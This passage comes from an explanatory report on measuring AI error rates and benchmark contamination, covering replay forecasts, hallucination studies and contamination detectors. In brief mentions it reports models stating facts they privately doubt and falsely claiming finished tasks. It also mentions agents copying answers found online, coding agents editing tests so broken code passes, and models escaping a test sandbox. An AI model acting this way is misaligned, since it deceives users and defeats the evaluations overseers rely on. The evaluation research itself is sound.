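The data leave out almost everything relevant to the company's assistant, which would reach the model through the API or an enterprise account and answer employees' questions about documents. A low error rate among consumers who ask about recipes and homework is weak evidence about answers drawn from a staff handbook. However, the company could apply the same method before switching models, by having the new model answer last month's questions with the documents the software retrieved at the time.

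Such a replay stops after one reply, so it can't show what an employee would have asked next or whether she would have noticed the mistake. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. People may also ask for different things when a model becomes more capable, which a replay of past requests can't capture. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a replay of one million.

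### Forecasts of fabricated facts

Several of the tracked behaviours count as hallucination or come close to it. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| False claims to have completed a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
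| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

Fabricated tool results became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the replay's forecast was within 5% of the real rate. Assuming no change from the previous model would have missed this increase. For fabricated facts, the replay forecast less than half the previous model's rate, but the real rate rose by a fifth, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

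In their registered analysis, Williams and colleagues entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the "no change" forecast look worse than it was. Correcting this one rate moved the average result from slightly in the replay's favour to slightly against it. Neither result was statistically significant.

GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3 per 100,000 is about 0.3% of replies, far below the 4.8% with a major error that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 Thinking. The two rates measure different things, so they don't show how the models compare in accuracy. The grader for GPT-5.4 does no fact-checking. It counts a fact as fabricated only if the model presents it as true after indicating in its own reasoning that it isn't, which is closer to deception than to ordinary factual error. If the model wrongly believes that a notice period is eight weeks and says so, the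 reply doesn't count.

The measured rate of fabricated facts also depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, so a future model could have a lower rate only because its reasoning contains less of this information. The grader for fabricated facts was also known to have lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are false alarms. This was partly why OpenAI, in the July card, played down the increases it forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol.

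The method does not require this narrow definition. OpenAI could forecast ordinary factual errors by passing the replayed replies to the web-connected grader it used in 2025, then test the forecast by grading real replies the same way after release.

Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. Using the WildChat estimates to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

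### News, law and medicine

Studies of particular professions usually do not need private usage data, because researchers ask the assistants their own questions or count errors that have already been discovered.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current events. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, so it is not a rate of false statements. They found major accuracy problems in 20%. The broadcasters chose the questions, and people who use these assistants may ask about easier subjects.

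The best-known evidence from law is a count of cases, which does not give an error rate. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases in which a party relied on material invented by AI, such as a precedent that does not exist. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025. The count shows that such errors get past lawyers and into court, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The total would rise if more lawyers used AI or judges checked more carefully, even if the models made fewer errors.

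Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools on about 200 questions of their own. In *Hallucination-Free?*, they report hallucinations in between 17% and 33% of responses, depending on the tool. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so the figure combines factuality and faithfulness errors. These tools retrieve legal documents before answering, much as the company's assistant retrieves its handbook. But they ran the tests in 2024, and some of their questions were designed to be difficult or contained a false premise.

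In medicine, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that a model had written from transcripts of consultations. They found that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinated, and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. This is a faithfulness rate, because the clinicians compared each note with its transcript. It is much lower than the figures for news and law, but it is a rate per sentence, not per note. If errors were independent, about 36% of notes with 30 sentences would contain at least one.

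## What counts as contamination

Information about a test's answers counts as contamination only if it lets a model answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure, so the same fact can be legitimate knowledge in one test and a leak in another. Contamination can distort benchmark scores, which a company will probably use to compare models if it can't pay clinicians or journalists to check thousands of replies.

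Suppose a model's training text included an article reporting that the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. A general-knowledge test that asks who won is meant to measure whether the model can recall such facts. But if a forecasting test asks the model to predict the winner as of January 2024, the model can recall the answer from the article, so a correct reply is no evidence that it could predict next year's prize.

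Tests of web search raise the same problem. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find online, and it is meant to measure how well a model searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without search tools. The paper calls this "not merely data contamination", because a model can learn an answer from its training data even if the question wasn't there. Under the definition above, this knowledge still counts as contamination if someone presents the score as a measure of searching, but not if the score only shows how often a model with a browser is right, whether from memory or by searching.

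### Five ways an answer can reach a model

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide contamination into five types. In one, the information reaches the model during the test. In the other four, it arrives in training and concerns the item itself, the material the item was written from, the event that later settled the answer, or the pattern that many items share. They order the types so that the main remedy for each type does not remove the next.

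| What reaches the model | Example | Remedy that closes it | Remedy it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item itself | A public exam paper with its answers | Keeping items private, or removing them from training data | None |
| The source document | Published case reports behind a private medical test | Tracking where items come from, and asking questions that need several sources | Keeping items private |
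| The later outcome | News of a recession the model is asked to predict | Using only questions still open at the training cutoff | Tracking sources, since they all predate the outcome |
| The pattern of the items | New word problems on a familiar template | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, or generating fresh items | Writing new items after the cutoff |
| Answers acquired during the test | A web page that lists the questions with their answers | Cleaning and isolating the test environment, and reviewing transcripts | Every remedy applied to training data |

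Their main conclusion is that a private test set, the usual remedy, closes only the first route.

Source-document contamination is hard to avoid in medicine, law and cybersecurity, where experts usually have to publish a finding before anyone can write a question about it. In one example, the developers of a genetics test keep every question secret but write the questions from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall which gene goes with which symptoms. That knowledge is useful to a doctor, so it counts as contamination only if the score is meant to measure reasoning from evidence.

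Later outcomes can contaminate a test even if the question never appeared in the training text. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the model's training cutoff is in 2024, its training text may include ordinary news reports of the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls predictions made with such knowledge "accurate but illegitimate predictions". According to that paper, telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem because models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge are too recent.

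Even a vague memory of the outcome can help a lot. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Let P be the forecast the model would have made honestly, Y the outcome and w the fraction of the distance from P to Y that the leaked information moves the forecast. The score becomes

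$$(1-w)^2\,(P-Y)^2$$

Suppose a model without leaked information would forecast a 30% chance of a recession, and the recession happens. Its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, would be 0.49. If the model partly recalls a headline about the recession from its training data, and this moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%, the score falls by three quarters, to about 0.12.

Better forecasts about earlier events don't prove a leak, because a model legitimately has more information about the months around its cutoff than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models against a crowd's forecasts, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, the pattern that auditors usually take for leakage.

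Unlike the other types of contamination, acquiring answers during a test depends on the particular run. A benchmark's developers can't rule out that someone will run it with open web access. The answer may also already be in the test environment, as when a coding task's version history contains the finished fix. The company from earlier sections could have this problem with its own benchmark. If the personnel department saves the approved answers on the wiki, the assistant may retrieve those instead of the handbook page it is being tested on finding. The main defence is isolation, but in July 2026 models taking a cybersecurity test got out of the environment meant to contain them.

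Angulo and colleagues also had two outside readers check what system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations disclose about the first capability score they report. None of the 38 documents in the final count addressed all five types, and none of the 12 system cards fully described a safeguard against any of them. The readers often disagreed about acquired answers. Ten of their 18 remaining disagreements on that type were about whether it could apply to the test at all. The boundaries evidently need sharper rules, which the researchers have since written but not yet tested.

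### Reworded test items in Olmo 3's training data

Training data can also contain a test item in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for such *semantic duplicates* and called training on them *soft contamination*. They count a training passage as a duplicate if learning to solve the problem in it would be enough to solve the test item, which includes more general problems with the same solution.

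They searched Olmo 3's public training data in four steps:

1. They took a random 1% of the pretraining and midtraining text, leaving out long documents, and all the post-training data for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without lengthy reasoning. This came to about 260 gigabytes.
2. An embedding model turned every passage and every test item into a list of numbers, which is similar for texts with similar meanings.
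3. For each item, software picked the 100 closest passages in each of five datasets.
4. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each passage was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those it flagged.

The results varied widely between benchmarks. All the problems in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests (78% in the first version of the study, from February 2026). The researchers also found that the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error. The researchers found no duplicates of the murder mysteries in MuSR.

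Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures for semantic duplicates as lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining text and their first judge missed some duplicates. On pairs they had labelled by hand, it missed 30% of the CodeForces cases in which one problem covered only part of the other. False positives raise the figures, and they accumulate when each problem is compared with many passages. If a judge wrongly flagged just 1% of unrelated passages, checking 100 of them would produce at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. The first judge's false positive rate on the hand-labelled pairs was as high as 5.5%, so the 75.9% figure depends heavily on how well the second judge removed the first one's mistakes. A stricter measure, which counts only the closest passage, gives 28.4% for CodeForces.

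The broad definition of a duplicate matters even more for MBPP. One of its exercises is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contains a function that does this, as would almost any large collection of Python code. The finding that every MBPP problem has a duplicate may therefore be due as much to how ordinary the exercises are as to leaks.

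Angulo and colleagues ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. It would have if someone copied an MBPP exercise and reworded it, so they count that item as leaked. If a programmer who had never heard of MBPP wrote the list function, privacy would have made no difference, and the model is at most familiar with the pattern. The Olmo 3 search counted both cases. Filters that developers use to clean training data rarely catch either, and no single filter the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

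### Answers found while searching the web

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, named the problem of a model finding test material during a search. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on public benchmarks and checked whether the agents retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents did so for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. They also did so for about 1% of questions on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In some logs, an agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

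Agents were more accurate on the affected questions of Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions may have been easier. The researchers ran the affected questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is only about half a point, which could still change the order of closely ranked models. The full effect may be larger, because blocking one site leaves copies elsewhere. On GPQA, agents were no more accurate on questions with a retrieved copy than on the others, although blocking the site lowered one agent's accuracy on them.

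In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated three levels of exposure, because a retrieved page can contain the question without its answer. At the lowest level, the search results include a site associated with the benchmark. At the middle level, a page contains the question, or the specific text behind it, but not the answer. At the highest level, a page contains both. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent, on six sets of medical questions.

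The agent found answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams. Its current answer was right 19% of the time before it found the published one, and 79% of the time one step later. The jump is somewhat exaggerated, because steps where the agent had not yet given an answer count as wrong. Finding only the question, without its answer, did not consistently help. Leaving out the questions whose answers it found would lower its accuracy from 87% to about 85%.

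Wang and colleagues report that search-time contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, citing biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which no benchmark-related site appeared in its search results, a gap that matches the reported figure. But the agent found the answer online for only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most two percentage points of the gap. The rest could come from differences between the questions.

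Finding answers online also does little to raise a model's score when the model can already answer nearly every question. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, so its leaked share (the fraction of items to which a model was exposed) was 60%. But it scored 97% without web search, which left almost no room to improve, and 99% with it.

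Forecasting tests are much more sensitive to contamination. To test a model on past events, researchers often let it search the web with a date filter that is supposed to hide pages published after a cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Filtered searches still returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

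Some of these pages had changed since their publication date. A 2017 database of missile launches, for example, now included launches up to 2023. In other cases the article was old but a sidebar linked to recent news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a page dated January 2024 that mentions the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The choice of search results can leak information too. In the same paper, a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 returned prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date had no special link to that conflict until 2023.

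El Lahib and colleagues gave an open OpenAI model different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with leak-free pages, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Its score was 0.108 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer. They had picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so a complete forecasting test would show a smaller improvement.

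### Related problems with other remedies

Engineers sometimes call training data "contaminated" for reasons unrelated to tests. Someone may have poisoned it by planting text that changes the model's behaviour, such as pages designed to make it recommend a product. Poisoning can harm users without affecting any benchmark score, and the remedy is better security. Text written by other models raises separate worries about quality. It is contamination in the sense used here only if it contains information about test answers, which it may well do. As Spiesberger and colleagues point out, developers now use models to rephrase large amounts of training material, and a test item still counts as leaked if it has been reworded.

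Tuning a model to a benchmark's style is harder to classify. A developer might train a model to end each reply with a single letter because the scoring software requires one. This gives the model no information about which letter is correct, so it is not contamination, although it makes comparisons with an untuned model unfair. If the model instead learns from the pattern of the items that the longest option is usually right, it has gained information about the answers, which is contamination in any test of subject knowledge.

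A model can also raise its score by interfering with the grader. Angulo and colleagues separate this from contamination by asking whether an action gives the model information about the answer or changes how the scorer handles an answer already given. A coding agent that looks up the finished repair has obtained the answer, while one that edits the tests so that its broken program passes has interfered with the grader. Isolating the agent from the web would prevent many such lookups, but preventing it from editing the tests requires a better-protected scoring system.

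### A practice exam, a textbook and a translation

Law students can legitimately prepare with past papers. A model that trains on past papers and then answers new questions has also learned something legitimate, provided the claim is that it knows the law. If the examiners reuse an old question, that item has leaked directly. New questions that closely follow old ones are harder to classify. An evaluator could change a detail that reverses the correct answer, such as whether a tenant signed the lease, and check whether the model's answer changes too.

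A textbook in the training data causes source-document contamination if the test asks the model to prove a theorem, the book contains a proof, and the score is supposed to show that the model can find proofs for itself. The book isn't a problem if the test only asks the model to apply the theorem. Keeping the test secret wouldn't prevent the contamination, because the book was public before anyone wrote the questions.

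A Spanish translation of an English test question shares few words with the original, so a filter that compares wording would miss it. Under Angulo and colleagues' rule, the item has still leaked, because the translation could not have been made if the benchmark had stayed private. If someone independently wrote a Spanish question about the same fact, the rule would not count it as a leak, even if the two questions were almost identical. The rule therefore depends on where a text came from, which outsiders often can't establish.

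### Is a familiar pattern contamination or learning?

Unlike the other four types, familiarity with a pattern doesn't involve information about a particular item, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as contamination.

The argument for including it is that the skill may be brittle. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models did well on newly written word problems but often failed when the researchers changed names or numbers, or added an irrelevant clause. Current models may do better, but the result suggests that a high score can come from recognising a template. Spiesberger and colleagues found something similar when they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the MuSR mysteries. Accuracy rose equally on the other half, but not on a different set of detective puzzles. They call this *shallow generalization*. The comparison is weak because the detective puzzles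 were very hard for Olmo 3, which scored 28% on them, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing.

However, people also learn by practicing on similar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, in which developers could aim to train on every common kind of task so that users seldom ask for anything unfamiliar. One of their own results partly supports it. Training on reworded MBPP solutions also improved Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, so the model seems to have learned some programming and not just the test. They reply that developers who take this approach should say so, because people usually interpret test scores on the assumption that test and training data are separate. They also doubt that covering many familiar cases is equivalent to handling new ones.

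Much of the disagreement depends on what someone uses the score to claim. Duplicates of MBPP exercises are ordinary training material if the claim is that a model can write common Python functions, but they undermine the score as evidence that it can reason through unfamiliar problems. No fixed degree of similarity separates ordinary training material from contamination, and Angulo and colleagues don't propose one. They ask evaluators to choose in advance a set of changes that preserve the skill being tested, then publish the scores on both the original and the changed items. A drop larger than chance would be evidence that the model relied on the pattern of the original items, but not proof, because a change can accidentally make an item harder.

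Most questions about parental leave are similar, and so are most leave policies, so familiarity with the usual pattern helps the company assistant as long as the company's rules are typical. The changed items worth testing are those where the handbook differs from common practice, because a model that relies on the pattern will answer with another employer's rule.

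## Detecting contamination with and without the training data

A developer can search the training data for leaked test items. Outsiders usually have to infer a leak from the model's behaviour. Those who run an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public, can read the probability it gives to every token, while customers of a closed model often see only its replies.

| What the auditor has | Methods | Who usually has it |
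|---|---|---|
| The training data | Overlap search, embedding search, canary strings | The developer, or anyone for a few open models such as Olmo 3 |
| Token probabilities | Min-K% Prob, CoDeC, the ordering test | Anyone who runs an open-weight model |
| Replies only | Completion tests, old items against new ones | Any customer |

### Searching the training data

The oldest method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) lists the rules that developers used at the time. The developers of GPT-3 counted a test item as contaminated if it shared any 13-gram with the training data, while those of Google's PaLM required 70% of the item's 8-grams to appear there. These rules can classify the same question differently. If a 40-word question shares only one 13-word passage with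 the training data, it is contaminated under the GPT-3 rule but not under the PaLM rule, because the passage covers only six of the question's 33 eight-word runs (18%).

Overlap search also flags harmless text. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) note in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so most web collections will match them even if the questions and answers never leaked. Embedding search, which Spiesberger and colleagues used on Olmo 3's data, can find the rewordings and translations that overlap search misses, but it also returns passages that resemble a test item only in style.

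NVIDIA's developers combined the two. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), their report on two open models, describes four steps:

1. Software reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. It compares the statement with every benchmark question, by shared n-grams and by embedding similarity, and keeps the closest pairs.
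3. A language model judges whether each pair is a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or only similar in style.
4. Software removes the sample if the judge finds severe contamination with any question.

The search was tested on a mix of over 10,000 altered versions of benchmark questions, including paraphrases, translations and cropped copies, and about as many harmless texts. The judge caught 87.5% of the versions made from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those made from GPQA Diamond. It wrongly flagged only one harmless text. On the real data, the search removed 20,671 samples, only 0.09% of the total, but these matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks.

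The search covered only post-training data, which is far smaller than the pretraining text. A vendor's statement that it "decontaminated" its data means little unless the vendor also reports which stages of training it searched, for which benchmarks, and how many planted copies the search found.

A *canary string* is a long random code that a benchmark's creators put in every file to make the developer's search easier. Developers who want to keep the test out of their training data drop any document that contains the code. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, at least one document containing it was in the training data. But a student who pastes three questions into a forum will probably leave the code out, so data without the code can still contain test questions.

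Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can search the web instead. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, assumes that a question found online is probably in at least one model's training data. Its web search agreed with the correct labels much more often than an exact-match lookup in public training collections. Finding a question online can show the company that a test is at risk, but not which vendor trained on it.

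### Surprising words and familiar examples

Text that a model has seen in training should contain fewer words that surprise it. Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues introduced, looks only at the most surprising ones. It takes the k% of tokens in a text x to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, and averages their log probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in L} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

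Here L is the set of lowest-probability tokens and E is the number of tokens in it. With k = 20, the value Shi and colleagues chose, a ten-token question has two such tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is (−4.61 − 3.91)/2, or about −4.3. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4, which makes it more likely that the question was in the training data. The auditor must still choose the score above which a question is flagged as contaminated.

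On Wikipedia passages about events, the method had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity, which uses all the tokens. The seen passages dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 or later, so part of the signal may come from differences between older and newer articles. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) show in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that such differences can be large. When their seen and unseen passages came from different collections, a classifier that read only the text and used no output from the model told them apart with an AUC of 0.95.

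Shi and colleagues also planted test items in a small extra training run and detected them with an average AUC of 0.86. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training example moves the weights. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the AUC was 0.91 at the rate they used and 0.64 at a tenth of that rate.

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, measures something different. A model that has never seen a dataset usually predicts an item better after reading another item from it, because the example shows the format and vocabulary. A model that has already learned the dataset gains little, and the example may disturb what it has memorised. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, therefore compute each item's average log probability with and without an example in front of it.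 The contamination score is the share of the N items for which the example makes things worse:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\ell_{\text{with}}(x_i) < \ell_{\text{without}}(x_i)\right]$$

An item counts as 0 if an example raises its average from −1.8 to −1.5, and as 1 if an example lowers its average from −0.6 to −0.7. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign of contamination. They also advise comparing several models on the same dataset, because a varied dataset that a model has never seen can score as high as 60%.

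CoDeC separated datasets in the training data from datasets published later almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9% compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. But the datasets also differed in kind, since many of the seen ones were parts of large text collections and the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. When the researchers trained a model on some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC therefore seems to detect familiarity with a type of text. This makes contamination hard to hide by rewording, which is useful to a developer, but a high score can't show that particular test items leaked.

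### The order of the items

A benchmark's public file lists its items in some order, and a model trained on the file may learn that order as well as the items. Oren and colleagues built a test on this. They divide the file into blocks of neighbouring items. For each block i, they compare the log probability of the published order with the average over random shuffles:

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{mean}\left[\log p(\text{shuffled order})\right]$$

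A standard statistical test, the t-test, then checks whether the average of the sᵢ is greater than zero by more than chance would explain.

The method controls false positives by comparing the published order of the items with shuffles of the same items. If the creators put the items in random order and the model never saw the file, the published order is one shuffle among many. In the simplest version, it then has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all 99 other shuffles, however capable the model is and however easy the questions are. Min-K% Prob has no such guarantee, because plain wording alone can give an unseen question a high score.

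To find out how many times a test set must appear in the training data before their test can detect it, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (weights) on text that included known test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong without any leak.) At ten copies, the p-values were below one in ten billion. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

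The test also misses any leak that doesn't preserve the order, such as when someone rewords the items, posts them separately or shuffles the file before training on it. It can't detect a leak of the source documents either. If the published order was not random, the test can give false alarms. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on MMLU.

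The early results on public models disagreed. In 2023, Oren and colleagues found little evidence of leaks. Their clearest result, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, had a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline given that they ran almost 40 tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, applied the same test and found significant results for every model it checked except the base version of Gemma. One of the benchmarks it flagged, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, so its items aren't in random order. That could produce a false alarm, although it would not explain why the base version of Gemma had no significant result.

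### Asking the model to recite

An auditor who sees only a model's replies can hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. In a multiple-choice question, the best part to hide is a wrong option, because a capable model can work out the right answer without having been trained on the item. It can't deduce the exact wording of a wrong option such as "six weeks, unless the employee works part-time", so if it supplies those words, it was almost certainly trained on the item.

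Other probes give the model less information. Shi and colleagues describe one from 2023 in which researchers gave ChatGPT only the names of a dataset and one of its parts, and it reproduced items word for word. A later version added the beginning of an item and asked for the rest. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) mentions a variant in which GPT-4 had to fill in a dataset's description card. OpenAI has probed coding models in a similar way. In all these tests, the auditor must switch off web search, or the model may look the item up.

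If a model recites a long, arbitrary passage word for word, that is strong evidence of contamination, because coincidence is so unlikely. Reciting a short or formulaic item is weaker evidence, since a model can complete "What is the capital of France?" without a leak. Failure to recite is little evidence that there was no leak. Zawalski and colleagues criticise such tests for missing many leaks, and a model may remember that the answer to a question is C without being able to reproduce the question. A vendor could also hide a leak by training its model to refuse to recite long texts.

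### Old questions against new ones

The remaining option is to compare the model's scores on public items with its scores on items it can't have seen. Programming contests regularly produce new problems, and LiveCodeBench collects these with their release dates, so an evaluator can check whether a model scores lower on problems released after its training cutoff. This works only while some problems are newer than the cutoff. NVIDIA's October 2026 report on Nemotron 3.5 uses 454 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025. The newest were well over a year old by then, so they were probably too old to count as unseen.

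Rewriting old test items is easier than waiting for new ones, but it may not reveal a leak. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) trained a small Mistral model on leaked MMLU questions, with three copies of each. The model scored 89.2% on those questions and 87.5% on reworded versions. A comparison model trained without the leak scored 45.1% and 43.4%. Both models dropped by 1.7 points, so the size of the drop would not have shown which one had trained on the questions.

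Unleaked questions from the same benchmark revealed the leak on MMLU, where the contaminated model scored only 47.5% on them. But on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the contaminated model scored 97.6% on leaked questions and 86.1% on unleaked ones, while the clean model scored 26.9% on the unleaked ones. The contaminated model had apparently learned a pattern that ran through the whole test. New test questions therefore need to differ from the old ones in more than wording.

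Items that differ more may also be harder. Contest organisers may set harder problems in one year than in the next. MMLU-CF, a newer counterpart to MMLU, has a private test set. Its creators reworded questions, shuffled the options and replaced some options with "None of the other choices". That last change probably makes a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original, so a lower score on MMLU-CF than on MMLU does not measure leakage.

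One remedy is to test several models and see whether one drops more than the others. Suppose that model A scores 90% on a public test of employment law and 78% on new questions, while model B scores 84% and 80%. The extra drop is

$$(90 - 78) - (84 - 80) = 8 \text{ points}$$

If the new questions are simply harder, both models should lose about the same amount. But with 2,000 public questions and 200 new ones, the 95% margin around the 8 points is about ±8, assuming all four scores are independent. It takes about 1,000 new questions to reduce the margin to ±4. The comparison also can't detect leaks that both models share, and model A could have dropped further for another reason, such as being better at the public test's format.

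ConStat, a method from 2024, uses a set of reference models to predict what a model should score on a benchmark, given its results on a comparable one. A score well above the prediction suggests contamination. Shihab and colleagues point out that this estimates how much the score is inflated, not what share of the benchmark leaked into the training data.

### Tests on models with known training data

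Detectors did well in the studies that introduced them, which usually tested them on models trained in a single stage on one large collection of text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them in more realistic conditions, on 25 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

The three methods were CoDeC and two forms of *dataset inference*, which combines many weak signals, such as perplexity, over a whole dataset. The original form compares the suspect dataset with a similar one that the model has definitely not seen. Post-hoc dataset inference uses a small model to generate the comparison text.

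Under favourable conditions, the original form was right in 28 of 32 cases on four parts of the Pile, a public text collection used to train the Pythia models. CoDeC flagged every part, whether or not the models had trained on it, so it was right in half the cases.

The results were worse for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3. Its post-training data included the practice questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not GSM8K's test questions, and nothing from MMLU or from DROP, a reading test. The original form of dataset inference correctly flagged the GSM8K practice questions in all three sizes of the model. But it also wrongly flagged the practice questions from MMLU and DROP in all three, perhaps because these differ in difficulty or style from the test questions it used for comparison. For the 7-billion-parameter model, CoDeC wrongly flagged GSM8K's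 unseen test questions and missed the practice questions that the model had trained on.

Across the 18 cases, the three methods were right 12, 13 and 9 times. Only three cases involved a real leak, so always answering "not trained on" would have been right 15 times.

In a clearer example of missed training data, dataset inference failed to detect practice questions from MedQA in any of the seven medical models that had trained on them. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, and careful tuning might improve the results. But an outside auditor doesn't know whether a model trained on the questions, so they can't tell which settings are better.

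Detection is particularly hard for pretraining data because each passage usually appears only once among trillions of tokens. The ordering test missed single copies even in a model trained on just 20 billion tokens. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) cites evidence that signals based on token probabilities may become much less informative at pretraining scale. A single copy may also do little to raise a model's score, so the hardest leaks to detect are not necessarily the most harmful.

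Reinforcement learning makes detection even harder. It rewards a model for its answers, not for predicting the benchmark's wording, so the probabilities that detectors use can change while the useful knowledge remains. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, which Shihab and colleagues cite among the evidence that developers can evade detectors, reports that even a brief period of reinforcement learning after a leak hid much of the signal. Most leading models now go through far more reinforcement learning than that.

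### How small a leak an audit can find

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the test is clean or that the audit was too weak. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for telling the two apart. Let m be the number of test items and e the strength of the detector, defined as the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. The smallest leaked share that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

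$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

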